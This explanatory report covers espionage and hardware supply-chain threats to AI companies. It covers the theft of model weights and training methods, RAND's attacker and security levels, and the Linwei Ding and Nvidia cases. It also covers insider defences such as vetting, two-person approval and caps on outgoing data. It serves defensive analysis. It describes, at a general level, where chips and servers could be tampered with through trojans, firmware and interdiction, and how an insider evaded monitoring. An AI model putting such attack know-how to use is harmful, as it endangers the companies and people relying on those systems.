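# Industrial espionage and tampered hardware as threats to AI companies

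## What do spies want from AI companies, and who handles the hardware on its way there?

Industrial espionage is the covert taking of a company's trade secrets, usually for a competitor or a foreign state. Companies that build advanced AI systems are attractive targets because they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on products that exist as files and know-how, and governments increasingly treat those products as a matter of national security. Besides hacking in over a network, an attacker can work through insiders or tamper with hardware. Insiders are employees, contractors or executives who misuse their authorised access or are used by someone else. In a hardware supply-chain attack, someone alters a company's equipment during design, manufacture, shipping or repair so that it harms the eventual user. For an AI company, the most important equipment is its servers and the accelerators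 inside them, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

People in the field take the threat seriously. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what AI security most needs. The top priority was a government policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, but Irregular could not sell deterrence, which is a task for governments.

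### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they condense the computing power, data and methods that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip the training. He still needs hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

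The size of a leading model's weights gives them some protection. They take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes this point when it calls the weights "uniquely defensible". Sending a one-terabyte file out of the building over a link capped at one megabit per second takes about three months. Most staff who use a model also don't need to read its full weights, so a company can keep the file on a few servers and let people reach it only through software that resists copying.

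Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of these methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but even an important one may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the researchers' workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The same training recipe may also be in source code, internal documents and its developers' heads, so a thief has several places to look.

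A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they amount to one model, and models become outdated quickly. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models. Other methods lose their value within weeks because rivals discover them independently.

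The value of stolen chip designs and cluster software depends largely on what the thief already has. A chip's layout files take a large engineering organisation a year or more to produce, but engineers draw them for one manufacturing process. A thief without access to a comparable factory therefore gains mostly ideas about how to organise the circuit, though he may also learn its weak points. Cluster software, which makes thousands of accelerators work together as one machine, is valuable chiefly to someone who already owns many chips. It is easy to carry, since even a very large body of code fits on a laptop. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, involved files about both chips and cluster software.

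Training data can be as bulky as weights. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. But much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so a competitor can often gather something similar without stealing anything. A rival cannot buy the company's methods for selecting and cleaning the data, which count as algorithmic secrets.

### Theft and sabotage

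Theft breaches confidentiality, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice that it was copied. Sabotage damages a system's integrity, so that it gives wrong results, or its availability, so that it runs slowly or not at all. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes how attackers' aims change when the target contains AI. Besides stealing data, an intruder may want to slow the system down, overwhelm its users with false alarms or quietly lower its accuracy.

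The distinction matters for defence because a cap on outgoing traffic does not stop a saboteur, who has no data to take out. Large clusters also suffer routine hardware failures, so a small, irregular fault that he causes may be mistaken for one of them. Training data is of little use to a thief, but it is a good place for a saboteur to plant corrupted examples. Still, thieves and saboteurs often get in the same way. An altered component that lets an outsider run commands on a server can be used for either purpose.

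### Attackers and security levels

How much protection an AI company needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
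| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial-espionage groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state backing | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
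| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state infrastructure built over decades | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, and the top countries can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. It says a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these states' top-priority operations, but does not guarantee it.

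RAND puts disgruntled employees at the same level of its scale as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though an employee has far less money and skill and much better access. A company at SL2 has therefore not planned for insiders at all. SL3 doesn't cover all of them either, because a state can bribe, blackmail or plant an employee, who then has the resources of OC4 or OC5 behind them.

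These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, and rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it was meant to block. The specialists largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least reliable for states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the method to algorithmic secrets, using 20 experts and 44 attack methods. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic secrets at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

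The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has made the top row of the table a design target. It brings together engineers from AI laboratories, government security specialists and data-centre operators, and wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, has no legal force. It adopts RAND's strongest attacker: an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can combine insiders, tampered equipment, physical break-ins, network intrusion and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The draft protects the models and the research and software behind them. It also protects the data going into the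 models, which an enemy could poison, and their answers, which an enemy could use to train an imitation.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research. Its models would be worth more for the discoveries they make inside the company than for sales to customers, so a rival state would have reason to spend that much to acquire them or, failing that, to stop the company from using them.

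Current security falls well short of this. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could feasibly protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. It concluded that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

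The same review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or two leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, but those weights escaped after the companies had shared them with outsiders. The lack of confirmed thefts is only slightly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most AI companies have no duty to report a breach. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone.

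### From circuit design to repair

Bengio and colleagues expect some improvements to come quickly but think that securing hardware supply chains would likely take years. This is largely because an accelerator passes through many hands. Somebody has an opportunity to tamper with it at each stage, though that isn't evidence that anyone has. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware supply-chain attacks as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers than attacks through software, because they require physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long-running operation.

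**Circuit design.** Engineers decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in detail, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. An insider on the design team, or an intruder in the design software, could add a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuit. Every chip made from the design would contain the trojan, which usually has a trigger that activates it and a payload that then carries out its effect. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designers simulate the circuit and prove some of its properties mathematically. These checks test whether the chip behaves as intended, and a dormant trojan can leave that behaviour unchanged.

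Chip companies license some ready-made design blocks, called IP cores (for "intellectual property"), from outside vendors. A vendor's engineers could alter a block before the customer receives it, and the same block may go into several companies' chips.

**Fabrication.** The design files then go to a fabrication plant, or fab. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, so chip designers have little room to spread the risk across suppliers. The fab shines light through stencils called photomasks to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, and builds up the chip in hundreds of largely automated steps. Mask makers and process engineers could change a mask to add or remove circuitry, or change a chemical step so that some transistors behave differently while the printed pattern looks right. They also handle the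 full layout, so a spy among them could steal the design instead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor installed in manufacturing can bypass all the other security mechanisms.

Packaging happens at another facility, which cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and mounts the good ones beside stacks of fast memory. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two processor chips to eight memory stacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, TSMC was making Blackwell wafers in volume in Arizona by mid-2026 but still sending every one some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging. The memory came from South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. Plants that could keep the whole process inside the United States will not start production before 2028. Packaging workers, memory makers and test technicians could substitute a part, secretly add one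 or pass a defective chip as sound.

**Board assembly.** A manufacturer solders the packaged chip onto a circuit board, along with power regulators, connectors and small storage chips. Some of these hold firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Anyone who supplies or loads the firmware could substitute an altered version. Assembly workers could also fit an unauthorised component, such as an interposer. In security, this term means a small board placed between two parts to read or change the signals between them.

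**Server integration.** Contractors build the boards into servers and racks. Nvidia's contractors include Foxconn, which is building a factory in Houston, and Wistron, with a plant in Fort Worth. Besides the boards, a server contains ordinary processors, network cards and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when its operating system is off. An attacker who altered the BMC's firmware would have the same control. The integrator's suppliers are also a risk, since IAPS says an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky and notes that AI data centres still depend on some of them, but adds that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

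During shipping, freight companies, warehouse staff, customs officers and resellers all handle the finished equipment. An intelligence service could intercept a shipment at this stage, alter the equipment and send it on to the buyer, a practice called interdiction. Because the crate is labelled with the customer's name, the attacker can target a single customer, whereas a trojan in a chip's design reaches all of them.

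During installation, data-centre technicians and outside contractors unpack the servers, connect them and set their passwords. They could attach an extra device, or connect a server's remote-management controller (BMC) to a network that outsiders can reach. Where an AI company rents space or computing power, many of these people work for other companies.

When accelerators and servers fail, the vendor's engineers replace boards, install new firmware and take faulty parts away. A technician could bring in an altered part or leave with a storage drive that still holds data. Even if a server was sound when it left the factory and passed every check on arrival, two years later it may be running on a replacement board that nobody at the company has inspected.

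## How have insiders taken AI secrets?

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding copied confidential documents on his company laptop and uploaded them to a personal account. He did not need to tamper with any hardware. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Seven months later the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

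### What Ding copied, and how

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software platform that runs its AI data centres. His task was to help GPUs run AI programs efficiently. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists many precautions that Google had taken by then, including guards, badge readers, two proofs of identity at login, and software that monitored and recorded certain transfers of data out of its network. Google also limited sensitive files to employees who worked on the subject. Ding was one of those employees, so he already had permission to open the files.

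On 21 May 2022 Ding started copying text from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his laptop. He converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. According to prosecutors, this helped him evade immediate detection. They do not explain why in the indictment, but a monitoring program that identifies a confidential document by its name, label or digital fingerprint may miss the same text in a new file. He continued the uploads, on and off, until 2 May 2023.

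The former Google engineer transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages by the government's count, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The charges sorted the secrets into seven categories. Some covered the internal design of Google's TPU accelerators and of the machines that hold TPUs and GPUs. Others covered Google's cluster software and a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers. None included model weights.

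### Two companies in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding. The young company planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined investor meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

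By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build cluster software to speed up the training of large AI models. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that supports start-ups, accepted Zhisuan, and one of its affiliates agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company. Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November. A company document he circulated a few days later mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-accelerator platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He had also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. He did not tell Google about either company.

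Ding advertised Zhisuan's value to China as well as to investors. His slides in November 2023 cited government policies that encouraged a domestic AI industry. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of many through which China offers salaries, research funds and other rewards to people who bring back knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to win.

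### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more Google files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the files he had uploaded in 2022 and 2023, which were still in his first account.

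Google left his network access in place, and six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December. He had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, after he signed the statement, according to trial evidence in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that on three days in December a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance, at his request, so that he would seem to be at work in California. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

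Google's logs had held evidence of the thefts for more than a year and a half. An investigator who already suspected Ding could find it quickly, but the monitoring had raised no effective alarm while he was copying. The alert in December led only to an interview and a signed promise. His outside business, which he had announced to a room of investors, finally prompted a full search.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

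When Ding's arrest was announced in March 2024, US Attorney Ismail Ramsey said he had been secretly working "to enrich himself" and two companies in China, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors did not at first describe him as working for a government, but in February 2025 they added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of trade secret.

Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the new counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. But in April 2025 he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two months later he wrote that the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems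 dubious", Law360 reported.

At the trial the defence argued that Ding was planning a start-up while still employed, as is common in Silicon Valley, and that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the alleged secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. That affects how much harm he did, but a person can be guilty of stealing trade secrets without passing them on. On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and that this was the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

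The espionage convictions failed because the evidence of Ding's intent came from after the thefts described to the jury. Prosecutors had told the jury that he stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he meant to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese government came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn. The prosecutors replied that he could have planned to work with the Chinese state from the beginning. They also argued that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime, which would have placed the crime after the evidence of intent. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

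On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but enough to support the theft verdict. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The legal analysis *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

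The ruling doesn't settle whether, by the end of 2023, Ding hoped to help the Chinese state, as he was then openly offering to do. But it removes the main judicial support for Rozhavsky's claim that Ding stole on the Chinese government's behalf. Ding's known ties were to Chinese companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a company in China is not the Chinese government.

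On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that in October he was appealing against his conviction.

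The US government meanwhile sanctioned Zhisuan on 19 October, along with MiraclePlus's management company and three related investment entities, barring Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets, so officials did not have to show that a state was involved. They also did not have to convince a jury. The indictment had not accused MiraclePlus of knowing about Google's files. Coverage of the sanctions can easily mislead readers. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage without mentioning that the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier.

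### The Nvidia affair

An intelligence service may also approach an executive, who knows a company's plans and can give orders to people with access to its secrets. In early November 2026 news organisations reported that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* identified the effort as Chinese. The allegation is that Huang was a target, and a target may give nothing away or never notice the attempt. Nobody has publicly proved that he spied for anyone or that Nvidia lost any secrets.

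On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an investigation led by a committee of independent directors and assisted by outside lawyers. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or the company's secrets. It also said Huang supported the review and had promised to cooperate.

Huang resigned on 12 November, according to GadgetBond's *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (2026). On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. It said that information from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). Combs's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that the investigation was still going on when he returned.

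The board's assurances are relevant evidence, but the directors had taken a position early. *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (YAC News, 2026) objected that they had vouched for Huang before they hired the lawyer Joon Kim to investigate. The announcement of 8 November supports this objection, since it expressed confidence in Huang while opening the inquiry into him. YAC News also noted that Harvey Jones, who became chair of the board, sits on the committees that handle investigations. The board may still be right. The government's information could settle the question, but the public has only the board's summary of it.

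When Huang returned, Jones remained chair, independent directors took on oversight of export controls, and Nvidia began looking for a compliance chief who would report to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries, so these arrangements do not imply that the board had found a leak.

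### Cases from other industries

American prosecutors came closer to proving state involvement in the case of Walter Liew, an engineer in California. Liew sold Chinese state-owned companies a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, that the chemical company DuPont had kept secret. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to obtain it. They also alleged that he recruited DuPont employees to steal it and, between 1998 and 2011, signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang Group and its subsidiaries, which used the information to design production lines.

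A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence. Prosecutors had also charged his customers, the Pangang companies, in 2012, the first time they had used the economic espionage law against a company owned by the Chinese government. The companies spent years arguing that the United States had not served its summonses properly and that they had immunity as arms of a foreign state. Judges rejected the immunity claims, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason, so there was no verdict on whether the companies had taken part in the scheme.

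More recently, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in the defence industry, was convicted of stealing trade secrets about technology that detects nuclear missile launches, tracks ballistic and hypersonic missiles and helps American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison, fined $100,000 and ordered to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. His prison term was almost four times as long as Ding's. California Insider reports that the case included allegations of a link to China, but a conviction for trade secret theft does not by itself prove that a government was involved.

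Two current cases about AI hardware concern alleged evasion of export controls. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee during an investigation into chip smuggling, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, according to The Next Web. Even if the accusations are true, they would not mean that insiders stole designs or tampered with the machines.

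### How far a foreign state is involved

The Ding and Liew cases involved two different methods of getting secrets. Ding had access through his job and copied the files himself. Liew was an outsider who, according to prosecutors, recruited people inside DuPont and sold what they took. The reported effort against Huang would be a third method, in which an intelligence service seeks influence over someone at the top. A company that watches only for large file transfers could miss the second and third methods, because an insider can pass on knowledge in conversation.

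Money explains much of what the two convicted men did. Liew had contracts worth millions, and Ding was offered a well-paid job and then had a company to finance. Ding's appeals to Chinese policy may have expressed a sincere wish to help his country, but a founder would also write them to attract Chinese investors and public money. Nothing in the charges against either man suggests blackmail.

The evidence of state direction is uneven. Liew sold to state-owned companies and was convicted of economic espionage, but the claim that officials launched the scheme comes from an indictment. The judge in Ding's case found too little evidence even that he meant to benefit the state while he was copying the files, which would be easier to prove than state direction. Nobody has tested the Nvidia allegation in court.

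American officials describe a much broader effort. In 2020 the FBI's director at the time, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every ten hours, and that nearly half of its active counterintelligence cases concerned China, according to California Insider. But an opened case is only a suspicion, and these cases covered far more than AI or trade secrets. More recently the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillation can work through an ordinary customer account, so even if the accusation is correct, it is weak evidence of theft by insiders.

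These prosecutions are more consistent with China rewarding people who bring technology home and leaving many of them to decide how to get it. They do not prove a campaign in which its government directs employees of AI companies to steal. Talent programmes, subsidies and eager investors can encourage theft even if no official asks for it. The difference hardly matters to Google, which has lost control of its documents either way, but it matters a great deal for deterrence, the policy that the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked first. A government that threatens to punish a state for thefts needs to know which ones the state ordered, and the Ding case shows how hard that can be to establish, even with the thief's emails, slides and files.

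The court record still can't be treated as a full account of what has happened. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and intelligence agencies may hold evidence of state direction that they will not reveal in court. Chhabria's remark about other countries suggests that the record may also be skewed. If prosecutors look hardest for thefts that involve China, those thefts will dominate the record even if other countries and ordinary competitors steal as much.

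The largest gap in the evidence is the thieves nobody caught. Ding uploaded files through a network that logged his transfers, asked a colleague to scan his badge in front of a camera, and advertised his new company at a public event. A more careful employee could have memorised the most important ideas, resigned, and joined a competitor a few months later. A well-trained spy could have stayed in the job for years. The known cases probably overrepresent careless insiders, and nobody can tell from them how many careful ones there have been.

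## How can a company protect itself against its own insiders?

A company has to plan for an employee who steals competently. The most detailed public plan for an AI company is the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which sets out rules for hiring, supervising and restricting staff. It is meant to protect against the most capable states, and it is stricter than anything AI companies have described doing.

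### Vetting

A company can start by screening job applicants. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Ordinary background checks offer modest protection. In Britain, the baseline check for civil servants and government contractors covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record. Kilbride (2026), in *Trustworthiness Screening in Regulated Industry*, points out that it includes no automatic check of foreign records, is restricted by employment law, and gives only a "snapshot in time". NPSA, the British government's protective-security agency, recommends in *Employment Screening* (2023) that checks be finished before the person starts work or as soon as possible afterwards.

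Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. The company would then check the answers against whatever sources a private employer may lawfully use.

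| Level | Screening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow the two-person rule |
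| SenL-5 | Form and interviews; repeated every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians of model weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

Repeated screening is meant to catch people who were honest when they joined but have since run into debt or been approached by a spy. But the most trusted staff are rechecked only five months sooner than the least trusted, and a spy who recruits someone the day after a check may have more than a year before the next scheduled one. Staff are also rechecked when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a warning.

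### Access limited to need

If vetting fails, the next defence is to limit what an insider can steal. In the SL5 draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network that has no outside connections. Nobody can write and run code interactively in an enclave, and programs can run there only after they pass tests and are cryptographically signed. Most researchers work outside the enclaves, where they can question the model but can't copy it.

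Companies also separate people physically. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Restricting access protects weights better than training methods, because researchers have to know a method to improve it, and they improve it by discussing it with each other. Google restricted files by subject, but this didn't keep them from Linwei Ding, because he worked on that subject.

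### Approval by two people

Some employees must still have dangerous powers, such as moving weights or changing the keys that encrypt them. Under the SL5 draft, two authorised people must approve each of these operations, and for operations on weights at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone. The draft also requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure rooms that house the network, and anyone below SenL-5 needs a constant escort there.

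Two insiders who collude can defeat the rule, so the American government standard that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs. A more common weakness is a second person who doesn't understand what the first is doing. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Burke, 2025) described how Microsoft engineers in China maintained Pentagon computer systems by giving instructions to American "escorts", who often lacked the expertise to judge them. One escort admitted that "we really can't tell" whether the work was malicious. An engineer who had helped develop the arrangement said that an escort would not notice a harmful program with an innocent name. To be useful, the second person must be nearly as skilled as the first, and AI companies have few such people to spare.

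### Monitoring

A company can catch an insider who stays within his permissions only by noticing what he does with them. A recent OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator, described in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), lists the usual tools for collecting security logs from across the company in one place, looking for sensitive data on its way out, and flagging people whose behaviour suddenly changes. But software that looks for sensitive data can miss copied text like Ding's notes, and a tool that flags sudden changes can miss an employee who has read widely since his first day.

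For this reason the SL5 draft also relies on what people report. Staff from SenL-3 upwards must declare foreign contacts. A directive from the US government's Security Executive Agent (2017) sets reporting duties for people with access to classified information. An employee who reports a strange new acquaintance gives the company an early warning. Concealing the acquaintance breaks a rule, so the company can act without proving espionage. Thiergart and colleagues want information security, human resources, lawyers and physical security to pool their information and suspend a person's access when the warning signs are serious enough.

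### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights even if nobody notices it. Thiergart and colleagues would build the cap into the hardware at the edge of each weight enclave, so that no software command could raise it. A 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion bits, so it would take about four and a half hours to leave at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about six months at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

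| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 14,000 pages of plain text, about as many as Ding took | 42 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| One page of plain text | 3 kilobytes | 0.00002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The theft takes 185 days only if the thief uses the whole link. If he uses only a tenth of it, to hide among legitimate traffic, he needs about five years, by which time the model is obsolete. He can halve the time by storing each weight with half as many bits, but this makes the model somewhat worse.

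The cap also limits how much the company can use its own model. A token of text takes up roughly 32 bits, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, or about 2.7 million thousand-token answers a day. That may be enough for a laboratory's own researchers, but it is far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which the company must guard as closely as the network.

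The cap is useless for protecting an algorithmic secret that fits on one page. To delay that page for 185 days, the company would have to limit outgoing data to one bit every 11 minutes, which would make work impossible. An insider could also take the secret without using the network. American prosecutors say a former OpenAI engineer bugged a meeting room used by executives with a recorder he had wrapped in toilet paper and put behind the television. He denies the single charge against him, intercepting oral communications, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The SL5 draft bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from secure rooms and requires walls that block sound. These measures could stop a recorder but not keep an employee from remembering what he heard.

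### Departures

When someone resigns, the company can close their accounts, collect their devices and search the logs for the preceding months, because an employee who plans to steal files has to copy them before leaving. If the company has serious doubts about someone, it should act immediately rather than wait for their last day. Google left Ding's network access open after he had signed a statement that he had deleted its files.

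These measures can't remove what a departing employee knows. Confidentiality agreements continue to bind former employees, but California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. The freedom to change jobs has benefits. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), which urges the US government to do much more against Chinese espionage, still calls the movement of talent "a legitimate and even beneficial aspect of innovation". A company could pay departing researchers who know its most sensitive secrets to stay at home for a few months while those secrets lose value.

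### What companies do now

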